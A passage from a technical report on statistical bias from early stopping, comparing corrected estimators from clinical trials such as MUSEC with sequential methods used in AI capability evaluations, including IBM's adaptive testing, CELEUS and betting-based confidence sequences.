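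In their letter, they recommend shrinking a single surprising estimate like that doctor's, which means pulling it toward the range of effects that earlier research makes plausible. Where several trials exist, they recommend averaging them all, and they warn that leaving out the stopped ones would create its own bias. According to Robertson and colleagues, Schou and Marschner later agreed, arguing that removing stopped trials from a combined analysis causes substantial bias while including them causes little.

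The twenty-task test supports their view, because pooling the tasks from every run gives the true pass rate. Discarding the runs that stopped early would leave only the runs that tend to score too low.

Marschner and Schou also showed that the downward error can have practical consequences. They reanalysed GUSTO, a trial that hadn't stopped early, and found that it may have underestimated the new therapy's benefit and so made it look less cost-effective than it was.

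In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (Bassler, Montori and colleagues, 2013), the STOPIT-2 team accepted much of this. They agreed that combining trials with proper stopping rules leads, on average, to only a trivial overestimate. But this depends on later trials being run and published. If a trial stops early and few others follow it, its result can dominate the average. Where the stopped trials are small, carry a lot of weight and disagree with the rest, the team recommended repeating the analysis without those trials to see how much the answer changes. They still advised doctors to be sceptical of any single small trial that stopped early.

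This last situation is the closest to a capability evaluation. A developer may test a model once, stop at the threshold and move on to the next model, so there may never be enough repeat tests to average out chance results.

### Corrections in practice

Medical trials rarely report corrected estimates, even though the methods have existed for decades. Of the 143 stopped trials that Montori and colleagues collected, 129 didn't report an analysis that adjusted for the interim looks and the early stop. Stevely and colleagues later examined 68 group sequential trials from leading medical journals. According to Robertson and colleagues, 46 of these had stopped early, and only three of those disclosed any correction for bias. Only ten of the 46 had stopped because the treatment looked effective. Most had stopped because it looked unlikely to work, which tends to make the reported effect too low.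 A later review of 19 cancer trials that had stopped early found no corrections.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for more than this in its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials. As Robertson and colleagues quote the guidance, methods that reduce or remove bias "should be prospectively planned and used for reporting results" when they are available. The FDA also warns that the bias can spread to any outcome correlated with the one that triggered the stop. Similarly, if an AI tester ends a set of related tests because the score on one of them was high, the scores on the others might be too high as well.

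The newest international text is *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry. It calls for "limited to no bias" in a trial's main estimate. If a trial may stop early because the treatment works, the organizers should decide in advance how to adjust the estimate and its confidence interval for the interim analyses. The guideline doesn't prescribe a particular method.

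Patients' results often keep coming in between the interim look and the formal end of a trial, so ICH asks for two analyses, one of the data available at the look and one of all the data. A large difference between them would need to be explained. AI testers could also do both analyses when some test runs are still unfinished as the score crosses the threshold.

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), released for comment that September, is labeled "Not for implementation". The guideline still appears to be a draft, since accounts of ICH's two assemblies in 2026 report the adoption of other guidelines. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* names one on good clinical practice in June, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* names one on drug stability in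 November. Existing regional guidance, including the FDA's from 2019, remains valid until ICH agrees on a final text.

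## The MUSEC trial: correcting an estimate for the stopping rule

The ICH draft leaves the choice of correction to the people who run the trial. That choice can matter a great deal, because well-established corrections can give widely different results on the same data. Robertson and colleagues showed this by calculating nine estimates from one real trial, MUSEC, which tested whether a cannabis extract relieves muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis.

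### A trial that almost stopped early

In the MUSEC trial, 22 UK centres randomly assigned 144 patients to cannabis extract and 135 to a placebo (*MUltiple Sclerosis and Extract of Cannabis*, 2012). After twelve weeks, the researchers used a rating scale to determine whether each patient had relief from stiffness. The estimand is the difference between the two groups' relief rates.

The organizers planned for 400 patients, with one interim look after 200. They would stop then only if the extract was clearly better, as judged by an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which requires much stronger evidence early in a trial than at the end. They measured the evidence as a z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). The boundary was 2.797 at the interim look, √2 times the final boundary of 1.977.

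| | Relief on placebo | Relief on extract | Difference | z-score | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim look | 12 of 97 | 27 of 101 | 14.4 points | 2.540 | 2.797 |
| End of trial | 21 of 134 | 42 of 143 | 13.7 points | 2.718 | 1.977 |

MUSEC narrowly missed stopping early. If 29 patients on the extract had reported relief at the interim look instead of 27, the z-score would have been 2.84 and the trial could have stopped with a reported difference of 16.3 points. The trial continued, crossed the final boundary and produced a naive estimate of 13.7 points.

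After the interim look, the organizers also cut the planned size from 400 patients to 300. Robertson and colleagues ignored this change so that they could compare more estimates, since only median-unbiased estimates are available for a trial that changes its size in this way. Their results were:

| Estimate | Difference, in points | Standard error | Compared with naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 13.70 | 5.4 | |
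| First batch only | 14.36 | 5.7 | +5% |
| Median-unbiased | 13.41 | 5.4 | −2% |
| Whitehead's bias-adjusted | 13.28 | 5.5 | −3% |
| UMVUE | 12.78 | 5.4 | −7% |
| Second batch only | 11.39 | 11.1 | −17% |
| Conditional UMVUE | 17.24 | 7.1 | +26% |
| Conditional median-unbiased | 18.51 | 8.0 | +35% |
| Conditional bias-adjusted | 19.09 | 7.3 | +39% |

The standard errors come from 100,000 simulated trials with a true difference of 14 points. The corrections for overall bias lower the naive estimate slightly, while the conditional corrections raise it by a quarter or more. The directions differ because MUSEC missed the stopping boundary and continued. The naive estimate is slightly too high on average across all runs of this design, but too low among runs that miss the boundary.

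### Corrections for overall bias

The simplest way to remove the overall bias is to use only the first batch. The trial cannot stop before the first look, so every run includes this batch and its average is unbiased. But this discards all later data, which in MUSEC means the results of 79 patients. Robertson and colleagues call estimates that discard patient data inefficient and "potentially unethical". If the trial stops at the first look, the first batch is all the data, so this estimate equals the naive one.

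Whitehead's bias-adjusted estimate uses all the data and subtracts the overall bias. The difficulty is that the bias depends on the true value, which nobody knows. Whitehead's solution was to look for a value that is consistent with its own correction:

corrected estimate = naive estimate − overall bias if the corrected estimate were the true value

For a trial like MUSEC, the overall bias is:

overall bias = (1 − I₁/I₂) × φ(e − d√I₁) / √I₁

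Here d is the true difference, e is the boundary at the first look, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. I₁ and I₂ are the information (one divided by the squared standard error) at the first look and at the end, about 313 and 394 in MUSEC. If the true difference were 13.28 points, the overall bias would be 0.42 points, and the two add up to the naive estimate of 13.70.

In the twenty-task test, which stops at the first look if the model passes at least seven of ten tasks, the naive estimate has an overall bias of 42 × p⁷ × (1 − p)⁴, where p is the true pass rate. Suppose a run stops with exactly seven passes, so the naive estimate is 70%. Whitehead's estimate is about 67%, because a true rate of 67% plus its bias of 3 points equals 70%. Guo and Liu's shortcut subtracts the bias calculated at the naive estimate, which gives almost the same answer, 67.2%.

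This correction is small because it subtracts the average error over all runs, most of which have much smaller errors than the ones that stop early. It also depends on tasks the model never attempted. If the tester had planned for up to 100 tasks instead of 20, the same seven passes in ten would give 64.4%. Grayling and Wason (2022), in *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial*, consider this a disadvantage when the size of the next batch is hard to predict. A tester who never decided how many tasks to run couldn't calculate Whitehead's estimate.

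### Why the UMVUE leaves an early stop alone

The UMVUE (uniformly minimum variance unbiased estimator) has the smallest variance among estimators with no overall bias. It replaces the first-batch average with its expected value, given the final total and the stage at which the run ended, which removes some of the chance variation.

Suppose a run of the twenty-task test continues past the first look and ends with 12 passes out of 20. The first ten tasks must include at most six passes, or the run would have stopped there. The 12 passes can be arranged in 85,035 ways that meet this condition, all equally likely whatever the model's true pass rate. On average, these arrangements have 5.38 passes in the first ten tasks and 6.62 in the second ten. The UMVUE is the average pass rate in the first ten, 53.8%, compared with a naive estimate of 60%.

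For results that follow a bell curve, the formula is:

UMVUE = naive estimate − √((I₂ − I₁)/(I₁I₂)) × φ(a)/Φ(a)

Φ(a) is the area under the bell curve to the left of a, and a = (e − z√(I₁/I₂)) / √(1 − I₁/I₂), where z is the final z-score. In MUSEC, the correction lowers the estimate by about 0.9 points.

When a run stops at the first look, the final total is the first-batch total, so there is nothing left to average and the UMVUE equals the observed rate. It is 70% for a run that stops at seven out of ten and 80% for one that stops at eight out of ten. Although the UMVUE is unbiased, it does not change the reports that are most exaggerated.

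Jung and Kim (2004) proved in *On the estimation of the binomial probability in multistage clinical trials* that the stopping stage and the number of successes together are a "complete" statistic for trials with pass/fail results. This means that only one estimate based on those two numbers can have zero overall bias for every true rate. Reporting less than 70% after seven passes in ten therefore means accepting some overall bias, whatever formula is used.

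The UMVUE offsets the high reports from early stops by lowering the reports from runs that continue, which already tend to be too low. For a model with a true pass rate of 50%, reports from early stops average 73.9% under both estimates, while the average for continuing runs falls from 47.5% under the naive estimate to 45.0% under the UMVUE. For a model with a true rate of 70%, the average for continuing runs falls from 62% to 54%, which doubles the error. If the capability threshold is 70%, the UMVUE makes a dangerous model that had an unlucky start look even safer than the naive estimate does.

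Robertson and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the MUSEC design with a true difference of 14 points. The trial stopped early in 37% of runs, and the estimate in those runs averaged 19.7 points. In the other runs, the naive estimate averaged 11.3 points and the UMVUE 10.6. They quote Troendle and Yu, who asked in 1999 whether a scientist who knows the trial stopped early is "any happier" because the estimate is unbiased overall.

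### The median-unbiased estimate

A median-unbiased estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Calculating one requires ranking all the possible results from the weakest evidence of success to the strongest, and there is no obvious way to compare a short run with a long one. The usual method, stagewise ordering, ranks any run that stops early for success above any run that continues, and ranks runs that end at the same stage by their scores. The estimate is the true value that would give a 50% chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed.

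Stagewise ordering can produce odd rankings. A model that passes seven of its first ten tasks ranks above one that passes six of its first ten and then all of the next ten, even though the second model passes 16 out of 20. Other orderings, such as ranking runs by their naive estimates, avoid this but have other problems. The practical advantage of stagewise ordering is that if testing stops at the first look, the estimate doesn't depend on how many tasks the tester would have run next.

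When results are on a continuous scale, the median-unbiased estimate after a stop at the first look equals the naive estimate. But in the twenty-task test, the median-unbiased estimate at first appears to lower the naive 70% by more than five points, to 64.5%, because a model with that true pass rate has a 50% chance of passing at least seven of ten tasks.

However, this comes from the coarseness of the scores, not the stopping rule. The same calculation gives 64.5% for a score of seven on a fixed test of ten tasks, because it fully counts a score of exactly seven as "at least as strong" as itself. Counting only scores of eight or more gives 74.1%. Bowden and Wason use a method from Jovic and Whitehead that averages the two, which gives 69.3%. So this method makes almost no correction after an early stop either.

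The median-unbiased estimate has been more useful in designs that would otherwise force a choice between low bias and high precision. The statisticians for TAO, a large heart-disease trial, compared it with the naive estimate in simulations. Its bias was consistently smaller and its typical error was about the same, so they planned to report it.

### Corrections that use the fact that a run continued

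Conditional corrections compare a run only with others that ended in the same way. The conditional bias-adjusted estimate applies Whitehead's method to these runs, giving the true value at which their average result would equal the observed one. It is also the conditional maximum likelihood estimate, the true value that makes the observed result most probable given the stage at which the run stopped.

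For a trial like MUSEC that continues to the second batch, the conditional bias of the naive estimate is:

conditional bias = −(√I₁/I₂) × φ(e − d√I₁)/Φ(e − d√I₁)

If the true difference were 19.09 points, trials that did not cross the early stopping boundary would underestimate it by 5.39 points on average, giving 13.70, which is MUSEC's naive estimate. In the twenty-task test, a run that continues and ends at 12 out of 20 (60%) gets a conditional estimate of 67.0%.

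The conditional median-unbiased estimate uses the same comparison but matches the median result instead of the average. If the true difference were 18.51 points, half of the continuing trials would have a smaller observed difference than MUSEC, and half would have a larger one.

The conditional UMVUE starts from the second batch. The decision to continue depends only on the first batch, so the second batch is unbiased among runs that continue. The estimator then averages over the possible ways to split the total, as the ordinary UMVUE does. In the 85,035 arrangements of 12 passes, the second ten tasks contain 6.62 passes on average, so the conditional UMVUE is 66.2%. Grayling and Wason give a formula that works for both kinds of data:

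conditional UMVUE = (I₂ × naive estimate − I₁ × UMVUE) / (I₂ − I₁)

For pass/fail tasks, I₁ and I₂ can be the numbers of tasks, 10 and 20. For MUSEC, the formula gives 17.24 points. Robertson and colleagues printed the formula with sign errors that would give a difference of about zero, but the value in their results is correct.

All three conditional estimates for MUSEC are higher than the difference in either batch, which was 14.4 points in the first and 11.4 in the second. This is possible because the estimates depend only on the total and the fact that the trial continued. They don't use how the total was split between the batches, because the split carries no further information about the true difference. A trial that continued and ended with MUSEC's total would normally have had a weaker first batch and a stronger second one, but MUSEC's first batch was almost strong enough to stop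 the trial.

Robertson and colleagues describe the data as quite "extreme" for this reason. In simulations, the corrections were much closer together on average. With a true difference of 14 points, the conditional UMVUE averaged 14.0 points over the trials that continued, and the two other conditional estimates averaged slightly above 15.

Conditional estimates are also less precise, because the stage at which a trial stops contains information about the true value, and conditioning on that stage discards it. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians haven't reached a consensus, but they slightly prefer conditional estimates because people reading a result know how the trial ended.

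### Conditional corrections after an early stop

The conditional corrections so far have been for runs that continued. A safety team would most want to correct a run that stopped because its score was high, but conditional corrections can give absurd results for such runs.

If the twenty-task test stops at seven out of ten, the conditional maximum likelihood estimate of the model's true pass rate is 0%. The estimate is the true rate at which runs that stop early would average the observed score. That average is 73.9% for a model with a true rate of 50%, and it falls to 70% only in the limit as the true rate goes to zero, because then almost every run that stops has exactly seven passes. An estimate of 0% implies that the whole score was luck. After eight passes the estimate jumps to 73.5%, and after nine it is 89.5%.

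| Estimate | Stopped at 7 of 10 | Stopped at 8 of 10 | Continued, ended at 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 70.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Whitehead's bias-adjusted | 67.0% | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| UMVUE | 70.0% | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Median-unbiased, ignoring coarse scores | 64.5% | 74.1% | 56.0% |
| Median-unbiased, allowing for coarse scores | 69.3% | 79.0% | 57.7% |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 0.0% | 73.5% | 67.0% |
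| Conditional UMVUE | none exists | none exists | 66.2% |

*Conditional bias reduction can be dangerous*, by Berckmoes and colleagues, describes this kind of failure. In their example, the results follow a bell curve with a true average of zero, and the study stops after the first batch if that batch averages zero or more. Suppose a first batch of 100 results averages 0.01 standard deviations, just enough to stop. The naive estimate is then only 0.01 standard deviations from the true average, but the conditional estimate is about one standard deviation below it.

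Halving the distance between the first batch's result and the boundary roughly doubles the error of the conditional estimate. Results that close are half as likely, so each halving adds about the same amount to the average error. These amounts add up to an infinite average error for any batch size, whereas the average error of the naive estimate shrinks toward zero as the batches grow. The twenty-task test has no infinite errors, because a pass rate can't be wrong by more than 100 points, but an estimate of 0% for a model that has just passed seven tasks is no more useful.

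Grayling and Wason compared nine estimators in five example trials and found that conditional maximum likelihood performed extremely badly in designs that could stop early only for poor results. It did much better in designs that could stop early for either good or poor results. If the twenty-task test also stopped at three passes or fewer, the conditional estimate after seven passes would be about 60%. The test would then nearly always stop at that lower boundary for a model with a very low pass rate, so such a rate would no longer plausibly explain seven passes.

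No other formula can completely remove the conditional bias after an early stop in the twenty-task test. An estimate with no conditional bias has to be right on average for every true rate. When the true rate is near zero, nearly all early stops have exactly seven passes, so the estimate after seven passes would have to be 0%. The estimates after eight, nine and ten passes would then have to be 267%, −750% and 8,500%. But when the true rate is near 100%, nearly all early stops have ten passes, so the estimate after ten would have to be 100%, which contradicts the 8,500% required above.

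After an early stop, a tester can therefore accept some bias, bring in outside information or collect new data. A Bayesian estimate uses outside information by pulling a surprising score toward what the tester expected beforehand.

Robertson and colleagues recommend choosing one main corrected estimate before the trial and reporting it alongside the naive one, so that nobody can pick the most favourable number afterwards. In the twenty-task test, a developer with seven passes out of ten could otherwise choose anything from 0% to 70% and cite a published method for it. They also warn that the gap between a naive and a corrected estimate doesn't measure the error in a particular trial, because an unbiased estimator is right only on average and any single estimate can be far off.

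### The closest match in medicine

MUSEC compared two groups, whereas a capability evaluation usually compares one model's pass rate with a threshold. Many small cancer trials are a closer match because they give every patient the new drug and compare the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink, with a fixed figure.

Grayling and Wason use a trial of the drug crizotinib in a rare sarcoma as an example. The researchers considered a response rate of 10% uninteresting and hoped for 30%. They used Simon's design, which stops early only for poor results. Porcher and Desseaux explain that researchers face less ethical pressure to stop these trials when a drug works, and want more data on safety and effectiveness before they start a large trial.

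The designs that Bowden and Wason studied allow a trial to stop early for good results, as in the twenty-task test. In one design, the trial stops after 19 patients if four or fewer respond, or if 14 or more do, and otherwise continues to 54. It is meant to distinguish a response rate of 40% from the 20% that standard treatment achieves. In this design, Whitehead's estimate had the smallest typical error when the true response rate was between roughly 35% and 65%. The UMVUE was the only estimate with no overall bias.

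The best estimator depends on the trial's design and on how people will use the estimate. Porcher and Desseaux recommend the UMVUE for Simon's design in general, and the conditional UMVUE for researchers who care only about trials that reach the second stage. Grayling and Wason found no estimator that was best in every respect. When both kinds of bias and the typical error matter, they lean toward Whitehead's estimate or Guo and Liu's shortcut. Because bell-curve formulas are only approximate, they advise exact calculations, like the counts of arrangements above, for pass/fail results in all but the largest trials.

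### Running a fresh batch

Testers of AI models often have a simpler remedy. When a model crosses the threshold, the tester can set aside the results that triggered the stop, run a new batch of tasks and report only the new score. The luck that helped the model cross the threshold doesn't affect the new tasks, so the new score has no conditional bias. The tester can also choose how precise the new score is by setting the number of tasks. For a model with a true pass rate of 50%, the typical chance error is about 16 points with ten new tasks and 5 points with a hundred.

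Setting the old results aside is essential. Adding ten new tasks to the original ten would remove only half of the exaggeration on average.

A test that always runs a second batch after a good first one is in effect a Simon design. The tester could therefore use the conditional UMVUE, which uses some information from the first batch without bringing the bias back. With seven passes in the first ten tasks and five in ten new ones, it gives 47.1%. This is lower than either batch's score because, given 12 passes in total and at least seven in the first ten, the first ten would contain 7.29 on average, leaving 4.71 for the second ten. The gain in precision is modest. For a model with a true pass rate of 50%, the typical error falls from 15.8 points using the second batch alone to 14.7, so a tester who can run a large fresh batch loses little by using that batch's score.

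This remedy is hard to justify in a clinical trial, because collecting a fresh batch of data would mean assigning new patients to a treatment that already looks worse. Doctors can't easily avoid this by giving everyone the better treatment, because then there would be no control group. The main estimate would also leave out the results of patients who accepted the risks of the original trial.

None of this applies to an automated test of a model. The developer can add safeguards before running the fresh batch, so the batch doesn't have to delay them. If the tasks are short and a program grades them, the batch mostly requires extra computing time.

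If the tester reruns the same ten tasks as the new batch, this removes any luck in the model's answers but not any luck in the choice of tasks. A model that happened to get ten tasks it was unusually good at will do well on them again. To estimate the pass rate on a wider set, the tester needs new tasks drawn at random from that set, because a batch of harder or easier tasks would measure something different. This means holding some tasks back from the start.

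The tester should also commit in advance to reporting the first fresh batch, whatever the score. Running new batches until one confirms the original result would reintroduce the stopping rule. The developer needs a rule for what to do if the fresh score is below the threshold, because a lower estimate could reverse the decision the early stop was meant to settle. A cautious developer might keep the safeguards in place until a larger batch shows that the true rate is clearly below the threshold.

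Some evaluations are impractical to repeat like this. Repeating a test of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work means recruiting and supervising new participants, because the earlier ones have learned from the experience. Other tests need expert graders, who are scarce. Very long tasks can take too much computer time to repeat, even when no people are involved. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser attack, so ten fresh attempts of that length would take 290 hours of running time.

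Small task sets are another obstacle. A tester who stopped after five of the ten exercises in CyScenarioBench would have only five left. For a model that succeeds half the time, the score on those five would typically be off by about 22 percentage points by chance. Writing more exercises could take far longer than running them.

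## IBM's adaptive testing of models: stopping when a score passes a threshold

Some AI researchers have started using group sequential designs for ordinary benchmarks, mostly to save computing time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research, describes one such design. It includes a rule that ends a test once testers can be confident that the score is above or below a threshold. A developer looking for a dangerous capability might want a rule like this.

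### Looks, boundaries and stopping rules

After each batch of examples, the software uses all the results so far to calculate a z-score for the difference between two models' scores, or between one model's score and the threshold.

In a test with one look at the data, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant, and chance alone produces one about 5% of the time. With five looks and the same cut-off, chance produces at least one about 14% of the time. Arviv and colleagues prevent this increase with a cut-off that the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977. It is the same at every look, but it is higher when more looks are planned. For an overall error rate of 5%, it is 2.18 with two looks, 2.29 with three and 2.41 with five.

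In the MUSEC trial, Pocock's boundary makes it much easier to stop early than the O'Brien-Fleming boundary does. The trial's z-score at the interim look was 2.540, above Pocock's boundary of 2.18, so the trial would have stopped there under that boundary. *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (2026) calls Pocock-like designs "aggressive" for this reason. They are still among the defaults in medicine and at large technology companies, according to *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026).

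The IBM framework has five stopping rules besides threshold crossing. A tester can stop when two models differ significantly, when their difference is too small to matter, when a meaningful difference has become unlikely, when the estimate is precise enough, or when more data would add little precision. Testers can combine these rules. Arviv and colleagues say the statistical guarantees hold whatever the reason for stopping. This works because the software widens the confidence intervals enough that, 95% of the time, the intervals at all the planned looks at the data contain the true value. The tester must fix the number of looks in advance, and the method assumes that the results are independent and that the z-score roughly follows a bell curve.

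In the algorithm for comparing two models, the tester chooses the size of the first sample and of each later batch. Both models answer the examples, and the software scores everything collected so far. It then uses gsDesign, a statistics package common in clinical trials, to test whether the difference between the models' scores is significant given the planned interim checks. Next it applies the stopping rules. If none is met, the models answer another batch. If one is met, the last instruction is to "finalize the evaluation and return the computed score".

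That score is the naive estimate. The method controls the error rate and adjusts the intervals, but Arviv and colleagues don't describe correcting the score itself.

### Results on a public leaderboard

Arviv and colleagues tried the method on the Open VLM Leaderboard, which compares 206 models that process both images and text. They used the models' recorded answers to about 14,400 examples from six datasets, so they could replay an evaluation and see where it would have stopped. The overall score is the average of the six dataset scores. They first checked the results after 600 examples, then after each additional batch of 100.

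A tester who accepted an interval of ±3 points needed only about 15% of the examples. Narrowing the interval to ±2.5 points took 20%, ±2 took 30% and ±1.5 took about half. Using all the examples narrowed the interval only to about ±1.35.

They also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. The sequential method could tell 76% of the pairs apart, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples could do so for 55%. The sequential method could use more examples, up to the full 14,400 when two models were close, so the comparison isn't equal, but it does show the value of using more examples for hard cases. For pairs more than two points apart, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples.

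In another experiment, the software discarded models scoring below 60 points and tested the others until their intervals narrowed to ±2. It discarded 86 of the 206 models early and used 30% of the total budget, compared with 50% without the cut-off. The discarded models' scores would tend to be too low, whereas a dangerous-capability test would stop early for high scorers and tend to overstate their scores.

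The lack of a correction probably matters little on this leaderboard. With 600 examples, the typical chance error is about two points, so a lucky early stop would rarely overstate a score by more than a few points. Most of the dangerous-capability tests described so far have far fewer tasks, so chance could inflate their scores more.

### A sound decision with an inflated score

In the earlier example, the tester asks 300 questions in three batches, and the threshold is 31%. Under IBM's threshold-crossing rule, the whole interval must be above 31%, and Pocock's boundary for three looks extends the interval 2.29 standard errors on each side of the score. The tester therefore stops early with at least 43 correct answers out of 100 or 78 out of 200, and needs at least 113 out of 300 at the final look. For simplicity, the tester doesn't stop early for low scores.

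If the model's true rate is exactly 31%, its score will cross one of these boundaries only about 2% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident in a decision that the model has passed the threshold.

If the true rate is 40%, about 30% of runs stop at the first look, and the reported score in those runs is always at least 43% and averages 45.7%. The average over all runs is 41.3%. Yet the interval contains the true rate in 97% of the runs that stop at the first look. With 43 correct answers, for example, the interval goes from about 32% to 54%. It misses 40% only if the score is 52% or higher.

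So an interval can be valid even when the estimate inside it is almost certain to be too high. The interval only has to include the true rate, which can be anywhere within that range.

The lower end of the interval is enough to decide whether the model passes the threshold. If it is above 31%, the tester doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 40% or 45%. But the lower end isn't a good estimate of the true rate. Testing stops at the first look where the lower end passes 31%, so it will often be only slightly above 31%, even when the true rate is much higher.

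### Which corrections would fit

The estimators used for MUSEC would also work here if the tester follows a fixed stopping rule. After a stop at 43 out of 100, the UMVUE is still 43%, while Whitehead's bias-adjusted estimate is about 41.7%. After a stop at 78 out of 200, the UMVUE reduces the score from 39% to about 38%. A median-unbiased estimate based on stagewise ordering would also suit the design. The tester can calculate a matching interval and p-value from the same ordering, which *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (2026) describes as appealing for reports.

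These calculations require records that a final score doesn't include:

- the planned number of looks and the number of examples at each
- the stopping boundary at each look, and any other stopping rules in use
- the results of each batch, and the look at which testing stopped

Calculating the UMVUE requires the stopping boundaries at the looks before the stop, and Whitehead's estimate also requires the boundaries planned for later looks. If the tester stopped because the budget ran out or the results looked convincing, nobody can reconstruct the stopping rule that these estimates are meant to correct for, though the IBM intervals would still be valid at any planned look. IBM's overall score gives six datasets equal weight, so the formulas for a single pass rate don't apply directly. The tester would need the results for each dataset and a version of the correction for weighted averages.

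AI evaluators don't seem to have adopted these medical corrections yet. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers, up to August 2026, on making language-model evaluations more efficient, and classifies 15 as mainly about sequential decisions and stopping. The survey describes corrections for choosing some questions more often than others, and methods that keep intervals valid whenever testing stops. It doesn't describe any of the 15 as adjusting the final score for the stopping rule.

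### Betting against a pass rate

The IBM method requires the tester to plan how many times to look at the results. A confidence sequence lets the tester look after every question and stop at any time, even for unplanned reasons.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a betting game. Someone claims that a model's pass rate is 31%. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets on each question before seeing the result, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Each dollar bet on a pass returns $3.23 if the model passes, and each dollar bet on a failure returns $1.45 if it fails. The sceptic always bets half her money on each outcome, so a pass multiplies her money by 1.61 and a failure multiplies it by 0.72.

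If the claim is true, she can't expect to make money. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20 (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*). She can therefore check her money as often as she likes and reject the claim once she has $20, with at most a 5% chance of error. If the model passes 44 of the first 100 questions, she will have just over $20.

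To get an interval, the tester runs the same game against every possible pass rate and discards each rate whose game reaches $20. After 44 passes in 100, the remaining rates run from just above 31% to about 58%. The game against the true rate is fair, so the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding it. That limit applies to the whole test, so it holds whenever the tester stops.

This flexibility can make it harder to detect a real difference. In simulated clinical trials that checked the data 20 times, Sokolova and Sokolov found that a group sequential design detected a real benefit 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a betting method. The betting method did better when the data were checked continuously.

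### CELEUS

*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of betting to language models. The system starts with a fixed pool of examples and uses a smaller model to predict where the tested model will make mistakes. It tends to choose the examples whose results would be most informative, but any remaining example could be chosen. After grading an example, it combines the known results with predictions for the rest and corrects for some examples being more likely to be chosen than others. It then bets on this combined figure and updates the interval, stopping when the interval is five percentage points wide.

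On three large benchmarks, CELEUS needed to grade only 3% to 5% of the examples, 54% to 62% fewer than a standard betting method needed. In a simulation designed to expose the problem with checking results repeatedly, intervals from an earlier system, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time, although they were supposed to miss it only 5% of the time. CELEUS's intervals missed it 2.1% of the time.

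CELEUS also reports a single score, which would be unbiased if the number of examples were fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues warn that "Fixed-time unbiasedness does not imply unbiasedness at a data-dependent stopping time". They rely on the interval for the guarantee at the stopping point.

CELEUS would be hard to use for many dangerous-capability tests because it runs the tested model on the whole pool before choosing which answers to grade. Grading only some of the answers saves money when people do the grading, but not when the main cost is running the model on long hacking tasks.

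The pool also has to be large if the result is meant to apply beyond it. CELEUS widens the interval to allow for luck in which examples ended up in the pool. With N examples and pass-or-fail results, its settings add this margin on each side:

margin = √(ln(80) / (2N))

For the three benchmarks, which have between 68,221 and 127,600 examples, the margin is about half a percentage point. It would be 8.2 points for the 322 virology questions given to GPT-6 Astra, and 33 points for a set of 20 tasks. Grading more examples from the same pool doesn't reduce the margin.

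### A fixed list of unequal tasks

Clinical trials usually treat their patients as a sample from a much larger population. An AI evaluation often has a fixed list of tasks, and the tester has to decide whether to estimate the pass rate on that list or on a wider set of similar tasks.

Suppose a list has twenty tasks, and the model always passes ten of them and fails the other ten. The tester shuffles the list and stops after ten tasks if the model has passed at least seven. The tester stops early in 8.9% of orderings, and the reported score in those cases averages 71.3%. Otherwise the tester runs all twenty tasks, and the score is 50%.

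The bias after an early stop is still large, but the tester can remove it completely by running the other ten tasks. This works because if the first ten contained more than their share of easy tasks, the other ten must contain fewer than their share. In the earlier twenty-task example, where each result was independent, running ten more tasks removed only half the overestimate on average.

Shuffling is essential because every evaluation would stop with a score of 100% if the ten easy tasks came first, and none would stop early if the hard ones did. In a random order, each position is equally likely to hold an easy task, so the first batch represents the whole list on average.

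Testers can't assume that their software shuffles the tasks. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, can shuffle them but doesn't by default.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026), each question has its own probability of a correct answer, and the confidence sequence gives intervals for the average of these probabilities across the list. Hsu and Shekhar use earlier models' results to choose informative questions, but found that choosing uniformly at random sometimes worked better. The intervals can narrow more slowly when uneven selection makes some questions very unlikely to be chosen.

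Repeated attempts at the same task cause a different problem, because their results are correlated. Suppose a model attempts each of twenty tasks five times, and its success rate is 90% on half the tasks and 10% on the others. If the tester treats these as 100 independent results, the standard error appears to be 5 percentage points. If the tester wants to estimate the model's average on these twenty tasks, the standard error is actually 3 points, since the mix of easy and hard tasks is fixed. If the tasks are a random sample from a wider set and the tester wants the average for that set, it is 9.4 points, because the mix could vary from sample to sample.

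Using the 5-point figure for the wider set would make false alarms much more common. If the true average is exactly at the threshold, the chance at any one look of crossing Pocock's upper boundary for three looks would rise from about 1% to 11%. Benchmarks with one attempt per question can have the same problem if some questions are related. HallusionBench, one of the datasets in the IBM experiments, has 1,129 questions about 346 images.

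A tester who wants a conclusion about the wider set of tasks should keep all attempts at a task in the same batch and treat their average as one result. Twenty tasks then give twenty results, however many times the model attempts each one. The bell-curve approximation behind the IBM method becomes doubtful with so few results, and checking the score after half the tasks would mean relying on only ten.

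## The UK AI Security Institute's optstop: stopping when an estimate is precise

CELEUS stops once its interval is five percentage points wide, whatever the score. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published optstop, a tool that works in a similar way but uses Bayesian statistics. It plugs into Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework.

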